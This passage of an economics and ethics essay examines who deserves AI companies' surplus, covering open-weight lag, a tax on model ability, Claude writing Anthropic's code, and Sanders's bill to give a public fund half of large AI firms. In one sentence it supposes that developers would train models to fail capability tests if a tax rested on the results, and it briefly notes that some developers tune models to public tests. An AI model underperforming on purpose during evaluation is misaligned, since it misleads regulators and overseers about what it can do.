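A real rival usually falls somewhere between a perfect substitute and a useless one, because it could have built a similar model somewhat later. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of how much later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month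 earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the gap on its general index of ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason for the difference is that some developers tune their models to the public tests.

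Suppose a rival would have matched the example firm's model after three months, and the surplus arrives evenly over the year. For the first three months the firm is essential, so its share is a third of $6.25 billion, or about $2.1 billion. For the other nine months the rival could replace it, so the firm's share is a twelfth of $18.75 billion, or about $1.6 billion. Its total share is about $3.6 billion. With a nine-month lead it would be about $6.8 billion. Both totals ignore that a real rival would push down prices and shrink the surplus.

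These gaps may make developers look more replaceable than they are. Followers can read about what the leaders did, copy approaches known to work, and train on answers from the leaders' models. If Kimi's makers would have needed two more years without anyone to follow, a three-month lag greatly understates what the leaders contributed. Nozick raised the same difficulty about patents when he noted that people who have heard of an invention seldom reinvent it independently. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

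On the other hand, a leading developer could be replaced by another company that keeps its weights secret, as well as by an open-weight model. That company may be only weeks behind, or ahead. The leaders have also relied on published research, since they all built on the transformer design.

### A tax on ability

If AI companies don't deserve most of their income, a government still needs a good way to collect the undeserved part. Mulligan proposes a tax based on the AI system's ability.

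Mulligan's proposal draws on optimal tax theory, the study of how to raise revenue with the least damage. A government can see what people earn but not what they are able to earn. It therefore taxes income, and a talented surgeon can reduce her tax bill by working fewer hours. If the government could tax her ability directly, she would owe the same amount however much she worked, so the tax would give her no reason to cut her hours. Mulligan argues that governments can observe an AI system's ability, so taxing that ability would avoid this distortion.

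Suppose two AI systems could earn profits of $40 billion and $10 billion a year at full use. The tax might charge the owner of the more capable system $30 billion, whatever the owner does with it, and charge the other owner nothing. At full use, both owners would then keep $10 billion. If the owner of the more capable system cut its use by a quarter, its profit before tax would fall to $30 billion and the tax would take all of it. Under a 75 percent tax on profits, the same owner would also keep $10 billion at full use, but the same cut would cost it only $2.5 billion.

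In Mulligan's model, the tax reduces the profits of the more able systems to a common level. This is a bigger problem for AI systems than for people, whose talents are partly a given, because a developer decides how able its next system will be and pays for the research. If it keeps $10 billion whether it builds the $40 billion system or the $10 billion one, it will build whichever is cheaper. Mulligan's claim in the abstract covers only how intensively firms use a system, not whether they build it. In another abstract on PhilPeople, he warns that any plan for taxing AI must deal with the usual trade-off between equity and efficiency. Here that trade-off would probably return at the research stage.

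A model's ability may also be harder to observe than the argument assumes. A public test works well when little depends on the result, but with $30 billion at stake, a developer would have a strong reason to train its model to fail.

The tax is also hard to reconcile with the argument from desert. Like Vincent's commons-rent tax, it charges a developer more for having a better system, even if the system is better only because the developer's staff were more skilled. A desert theorist should want that developer to keep more, but in the example both developers keep $10 billion.

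### When the model does the work

All of these calculations treat the developer as the supplier of the labour, but AI models now do much of it at the leading companies. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September 2026 and that productivity rose 45-fold.

Deciding what code to write is harder than writing it. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that, by the company's own figure, Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. People therefore still lead most of the work, and an architect who lays no bricks still has a good claim to have designed the house. But this supports a claim by the people who made the decisions, and that claim will weaken if models come to make more of them.

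The company could reply that Claude is a tool, and that a carpenter with a power saw still did the carpentry. This is reasonable, but it raises the same issue as Behrle's house. If an engineer produces 45 times as much code because of a model, most of the increase depends on the people who made the model possible, and she is only one of them.

The company's earlier researchers are also among those people, so some of the credit for Claude's code goes to them, and some goes to the programmers whose public code helped train it. Suppose that staff write 10 lines of every 100 and Claude writes 90, and that credit for Claude's lines is divided equally among the developer, the data and the methods. The developer's side can then claim 40 lines, 30 of them through past work. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, but the example shows that as staff write less, more of the developer's claim depends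 on what went into earlier models.

If Claude is instead a worker in its own right, the company is like the master in Locke's example whose servant cut the turfs. The company may own what Claude produced, but it doesn't deserve it on the basis of labour, because Claude did the work.

Behrle quotes an example from Mulligan that helps show how labour turns into ownership here. A capitalist has tools that are useless without workers. One worker can produce $10 with them, and a second adds $7. Averaging what each person adds across the six orders in which the three could join gives the capitalist $9 of the $17 and each worker $4.

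If the capitalist replaces one worker with a machine that does the same job, the capitalist can produce $10 alone, and the remaining worker still adds $7. Leaving aside the cost of the machine, the capitalist's share rises to $13.50 and the worker's falls to $3.50. With two machines, the capitalist gets all $17. The capitalist's measured contribution has then nearly doubled with no extra work. The Shapley value depends on what each participant brings, regardless of whether they made, bought or inherited it.

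The same would happen to an AI developer that replaced its researchers with its own models. A calculation of this kind could give the developer a larger share of the surplus each year, while its staff did less to produce that surplus. Its claim would then rest mainly on owning the models instead of on labour, though it might still be a good claim of entitlement.

Tax law already treats AI models as capital, even though, as Irwin (2026) points out, they carry out tasks that people usually perform. Irwin also describes the argument that governments tax labour much more heavily than capital in order to encourage innovation. Supporters of a robot tax want to remove the resulting tax advantage of choosing AI over a human worker. A developer that defends its surplus as the reward of labour would find it awkward to oppose them, because it would be asking for the lower rate on the grounds that capital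 did the work.

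## 2026: proposals for public ownership stakes in AI companies

If a developer's claim to the surplus rests mainly on owning its models, the public could get a share by owning part of the developer. On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give a government fund half of every large AI company in the United States. OpenAI and President Donald Trump have also suggested public stakes, for different reasons.

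### How the bill would work

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. Sanders's fund would get its investments from a tax that companies pay in newly issued shares. A company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000 to the fund, so a shareholder who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent.

The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, so Google would have to split AI from advertising. The separated AI company couldn't belong to any entity in another line of business. Read literally, this rule would stop Amazon and Google from keeping their shares in Anthropic.

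Sanders calls the tax one-time, but under the bill it also applies whenever a taxed company issues more shares. For every share the company sells to an investor or gives to an employee, it must give the fund one free. Suppose a taxed company worth $200 billion sells new shares for $10 billion. The company is now worth $210 billion, and the fund's half rises from $100 billion to $105 billion. The new investors won't accept shares worth less than the $10 billion they paid, so the earlier private shareholders lose $5 billion. In effect, the fund takes half of whatever the company raises by selling shares. The company could avoid this by borrowing instead.

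A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the fund's shares and put as many directors on each company's board as those shares allow. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and could do so even at the expense of other shareholders.

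With half of the votes, the fund could block a proposal that needs a majority but couldn't pass one alone. In a company with many small shareholders, it would usually win anyway, because many of them don't vote.

Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's Senate office estimates that this would provide more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people.

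The source of the cash is less clear. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Companies generally pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so to pay the fund $350 billion they would have to pay out $700 billion in total. At its offer price, Anthropic's part of this would be $75 billion a year, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't yet profitable. The $1,000 is therefore what the fund might pay if the companies earn the profits investors expect.

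### The argument from collective knowledge

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a newspaper article published before the bill, Sanders argues that developers built AI on "our collective intelligence", including books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations. He adds the general principle that the public should share in the wealth a public resource generates, and concludes that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity".

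The principle is plausible, but it doesn't determine how large the public's share should be. The public already gets some of the benefit through taxes and cheap products, and someone could accept everything Sanders says about collective knowledge and still think that share is enough. The bill's findings go further than the article and describe AI itself as a public resource. That doesn't follow from how developers made AI, just as drawing water from a public river doesn't make a brewery's beer a public resource, though the brewery may owe something for the water.

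Sanders also says that AI companies have "essentially" stolen the creative work of millions of people. This fits badly with the first argument, because a developer can't have stolen a novel from the novelist if it was a public resource. If the novel was hers, she is the one who should be paid. The bill would give her the same payment as a neighbour who has never written anything, which is a poor remedy for theft, though it makes sense as a share of a common inheritance.

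At his press conference, Sanders came close to making a third argument, that everyone has personally contributed to AI. Larkin (2026), in *Sanders Proposes the 'American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act'*, quotes him as saying that every tweet, email and article people send out is "part of AI". But by any measure of contribution, some people's writing has mattered far more than others', so this argument is also a weak reason for equal payments.

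Neither the article nor the bill explains why the public should get half. Simon's estimate of the value of social capital would support 90 percent, while Paine's rule for land could support as little as 10 percent. Even a correct estimate of how much inherited knowledge contributed would not establish that people alive today may collect for it. Half makes more sense as a share of voting power, because it is the smallest stake that can block any majority vote.

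The list of taxed companies also fits the argument poorly. A chipmaker with $200 million in sales to AI data centres would lose half its shares, even if it had never copied a book. So would a developer that had licensed all its training data. Sanders could reply that chipmakers profit from the demand for models trained on public text. But power companies and construction firms also profit from that demand, and they would be taxed only if they were in one of the listed businesses.

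The hardest gap to fill is between humanity and Americans, because people all over the world wrote the text but the bill would spend the money in the United States. Divided among eight billion people, $350 billion would come to about $44 each. A defender could say that Congress answers to Americans, much as Rawls limited the difference principle to one society. That reasonably explains what Congress owes its citizens, but it replaces Sanders's premise about humanity's knowledge with one about national government.

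The location of AI developers would limit a British dividend fund like the one the Labour politician Liam Byrne has called for. British writers' work is in the training data, but Britain has no independent AI developer as valuable as OpenAI or Anthropic, so a tax on British companies' shares would capture little of the surplus. If the fund bought American shares instead, the price would already include the expected profits.

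### Other proposals for a public stake

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the American law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025) had already proposed a tax of this kind, in which companies developing generative AI would make a one-time payment in shares. They give four reasons: the companies used people's work without permission, AI will displace workers, it can reproduce discrimination, and it concentrates wealth.

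The first reason is about contribution, and their version has an advantage over Sanders's. They point out that most of the copyrighted material in training data comes from ordinary people on sites such as Reddit and YouTube, who will never register a copyright or join a royalty scheme. They argue that because nobody can trace these people's contributions, the remedy should go to society as a whole. As a smaller-scale precedent, they cite a settlement approved by a court in 2025, in which the facial recognition company Clearview compensated people with a 23 percent stake in the company. However, that stake was for the group with the legal claim, not for the general public.

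Their other reasons don't depend on anyone having contributed. A displaced driver has a claim based on need whether or not he ever posted online, and preventing discrimination is a reason to give the public influence over a company, not a payment. This makes the proposal less fragile than Sanders's, since it could survive if the argument about training data failed. But such different reasons would probably support different stakes, and combining them doesn't show which stake is right.

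OpenAI's plan relies much less on contribution. In April 2026 the company proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that people could then share in this growth "regardless of their starting wealth or access to capital". This is a case for wider ownership, especially for people without investments. OpenAI presented the proposal as part of a response to problems such as lost jobs.

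According to Fortune, some people in the industry expected companies to donate between 1 and 5 percent of their shares. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was suggesting 5 percent from each leading company. If the companies covered by Sanders's estimate are worth $14 trillion in total, a 5 percent stake would be worth $700 billion. Paying out a twentieth of that each year would give every American about $100.

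A donation is voluntary, so it avoids any dispute over who owns the surplus. But if the plan requires every leading company to take part, OpenAI can consent only for itself. The shares may also be closer to a payment for insurance than a gift. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

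Trump has said less about why the public should have a stake. Roll Call quotes him in June as saying that there is "so much money" in AI that companies could give pieces of it to the public, which "essentially becomes a partner". Later that month he said a stake would make the American people rich (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). He didn't say what the public had contributed, as partners usually do. His remarks are best read as arguing that the gains are large enough to share, and that the companies' agreement would make the transfer acceptable. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, notes that Trump's government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for the proposed AI stake.

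Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued from need. In an essay that Roll Call quotes, he wrote that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, many people will need long-term income support. He suggested funding it with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, and mentioned universal capital accounts as an alternative. Anthropic decides who receives money from its own fund.

| Proposal | How the public would get a share | Main grounds |
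|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Compulsory transfer of half the shares | Contribution, political control |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | Compulsory one-time tax in shares | Contribution, need, political control |
| OpenAI's fund | Donated shares, reportedly 5 percent | Need, consent |
| Trump's remarks | Shares from companies, amount unstated | Consent |
| Amodei's essay | Taxes on companies or capital gains | Need |

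Sanders warns that AI could have catastrophic consequences, and he uses this as a reason for the public to control the companies. He doesn't argue that people are owed money for living with the danger.

### Oil in the ground

Sanders compares his fund with those of Norway and Alaska, which both began with oil revenue. He says Norway's fund is worth more than $2 trillion. According to the bill, Alaska's fund paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

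The comparison helps answer a developer who says that the whole surplus comes from skilled work. Finding and drilling for oil under the North Sea also takes great skill, yet Norway taxes the companies' oil profits at 78 percent, and they keep drilling. Labour of this kind earns a reward without entitling the driller to the oil's full value.

Norway, however, had a claim to the oil before any company arrived. In Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, says that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds came from resources that governments already owned or controlled. A company that drilled without a licence would have been taking the state's oil. No government owned the text on the web, which belonged to millions of people or to nobody.

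Congress could try to change this for the future by requiring a licence to train on public text. But a licence to drill is valuable because two companies can't pump the same barrel, while any number of developers can train on the same page. Norway also saves its oil money partly because later generations will have less oil, whereas they will have just as much text. A better reason to save the proceeds of AI would be that paid work might become scarce.

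The funds also invest differently. Norway and Alaska turn oil money into shares in thousands of companies, which protects them if the price of oil falls. Sanders's fund would hold only shares in AI companies and couldn't sell them to buy other assets. If AI shares fell by half, a payment of $1,000 would become $500. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, likewise argues that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries behind the existing funds.

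### What shares do that a profit tax doesn't

Sanders says that stock is "far more valuable" than a share of profits. This is doubtful over the long run, because investors value stock for the profits they expect it to bring. Half the shares should be worth about as much as half of all the money the company will ever pay its owners.

An ownership stake would give the public a claim earlier than a profit tax would, because a company's shares can be valuable before it makes a profit. OpenAI is still losing money, so it would owe nothing under most profit taxes, but half of the company would be worth $425 billion at the $850 billion valuation that Stan gives.

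A public ownership stake is also harder to avoid than a tax on profits. A company can lower its taxes by reporting profits through a subsidiary in another country, but whoever owns half the parent also owns half of what the subsidiary earns. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that a tax on shares could reach the businesses of tax-exempt organisations. They also value ownership because shareholders can see some information and vote on decisions before harm occurs.

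One large disadvantage of a stake is that it takes ordinary return along with the surplus. A 50% stake in the example firm would take $20 billion of its $40 billion annual profit, of which $12.5 billion is surplus and $7.5 billion is ordinary return. A tax that took half of the surplus alone would leave the ordinary return untouched.

This may not affect decisions about money already spent, but it matters to people thinking of starting a company. Suppose they can invest $100 million and will get back $150 million. The table compares three forms of a 50 percent tax, with amounts in millions of dollars. Under a cash-flow tax, the government refunds half of the investment at the start and takes half of the proceeds at the end, as a partner would.

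| Tax | Owners put in | Owners get back | Owners' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Half of profits | 100 | 125 | 25 |
| Cash-flow tax at 50 percent | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Half of the shares | 100 | 75 | −25 |

The cash-flow tax halves the owners' gain but also halves what they had to put in, so they still earn 50 percent on their money. The tax on shares takes half the proceeds without covering any of the cost, which turns a profitable investment into a loss. A fund that bought half the company at the start for $50 million would avoid the problem, but the public would have to risk its own money.

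As AI takes over more work, governments will also have to replace some of the revenue they now raise by taxing wages. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argued in January 2026 that taxes on consumption could replace much of it at first. Owners of AI companies would pay these taxes when they spent their profits, whatever form those profits took. But if AI systems eventually used most of what the economy produced to build more AI, people's consumption would be too small to raise enough revenue, and governments would need to tax the AI systems or the resources they use.

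A public stake would be useful at that later stage, because its value would grow with the companies even if their owners spent very little. The fund would still have trouble paying anyone if the companies reinvested everything instead of paying dividends. Its directors could press for dividends, but these would slow the growth of the public's investment.

### Taking half of a company

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect shareholders to sue on this ground. They answer that the power to tax lets Congress claim property without paying its market value, as long as the proceeds serve the general welfare. If a court disagreed, the government would owe the full value of the shares, which Sanders estimates at $7 trillion, about as much as the federal government spends in a year.

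A court victory wouldn't settle whether the tax is fair. Someone who bought an Anthropic share for $83 would own half as much of the company after the tax, so the share would be worth about $41.50 if nothing else changed. An early investor who had already sold would lose nothing, so the tax would fall on many shareholders who never received the gains Sanders objects to.

Some of those shareholders are ordinary savers. A retired teacher with $50,000 of AI shares in her pension would lose $25,000 and receive $1,000 a year, so she would need 25 years to recover the loss, ignoring interest. Someone with no savings would gain from the first payment. Most poor people would probably gain overall, but equal payments are an inefficient way to help them, since nine-tenths of the money would go to people outside the poorest tenth.

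Sanders could defend the tax by repeating the charge of theft, since people who buy stolen goods generally can't keep them, but the shares weren't stolen. The developer may owe compensation for what it copied, but Sanders's argument doesn't show that it owes half of the company.

### Investment and relocation

The Center Square reports warnings that the tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive the business abroad. The bill tries to prevent the simplest way of avoiding the tax, which is to move a company's headquarters to another country on paper. The company would generally still count as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new company, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States.

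This wouldn't stop someone from starting a company elsewhere. It also wouldn't remove the odd incentive created by the revenue threshold. A company keeps all its shares at $199 million in yearly AI sales but loses half at $201 million, so a developer near the threshold might do better to turn customers away. Splitting into several companies wouldn't help, because the bill counts companies under common control together.

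Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that any forecast about investment is speculative, but think the profits from AI are large enough to attract investors despite a new tax. That is easy to believe for a 5 percent stake, but much harder for one that also takes half of every new share issue.

Sanders may not regard less investment as a serious drawback. In his office's announcement, he says Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could welcome a tax that discourages it. But slower growth would also mean a smaller fund, and the bill is meant to provide both public control and a rising income.

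### Owner and regulator

The government would face the same tension. DeHaven objects that a government can't regulate companies neutrally when it partly owns them and also buys from, taxes and investigates them. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, says that even the much smaller stake under discussion with OpenAI raises questions about conflicts in regulation.

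One reply is that a government already gains from the profits of companies it regulates, because it taxes them. A 50 percent profit tax would give it much the same financial interest as half of the shares. With public shares, however, voters would receive a yearly payment and could see it shrink. If regulators delayed a dangerous model and the delay cut everyone's payment by $200, they might anger households that would never have noticed a fall in tax revenue, even if the delay was right.

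The bill bars commissioners from owning shares in AI companies, requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter, and forbids it from using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. The last rule doesn't fully answer Kimball, because Congress could pay for a rescue with other money, and it might feel more pressure to do so if every household depended on the companies.

American Action Forum also objects that the fund would put directors on the boards of competing companies with orders to pursue the same goals. American antitrust law already forbids one person from serving as a director of two competitors. The bill tells the commission not to coordinate competitors' conduct, but the group asks how anyone could enforce this when all the directors have the same instructions. If they all vote to delay a release for the sake of public safety, the companies will have acted alike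 without anyone arranging it. Someone worried about a race between developers might consider these parallel delays the best feature of the bill.

A fund with non-voting shares would avoid most of these problems. But it would lack the voting power that Sanders seems to want most, and would work much like a tax on profits.

### Public support and the bill's prospects

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* reports that 69 percent supported requiring the big AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Another version of the question told people that Sanders had proposed making AI companies hand over "50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support for that version was 64 percent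 overall and 48 percent among Republicans.

That wording includes who would own the fund but leaves out government directors and what present shareholders would lose. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists the effect of survey wording among the counterarguments. Even a perfectly worded poll could not show whether the companies deserve to keep their shares, because it would measure only what voters are willing to impose on them.

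The Senate sent the bill, now numbered S. 4825, to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In mid-August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed one sponsor and no action since the referral. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.
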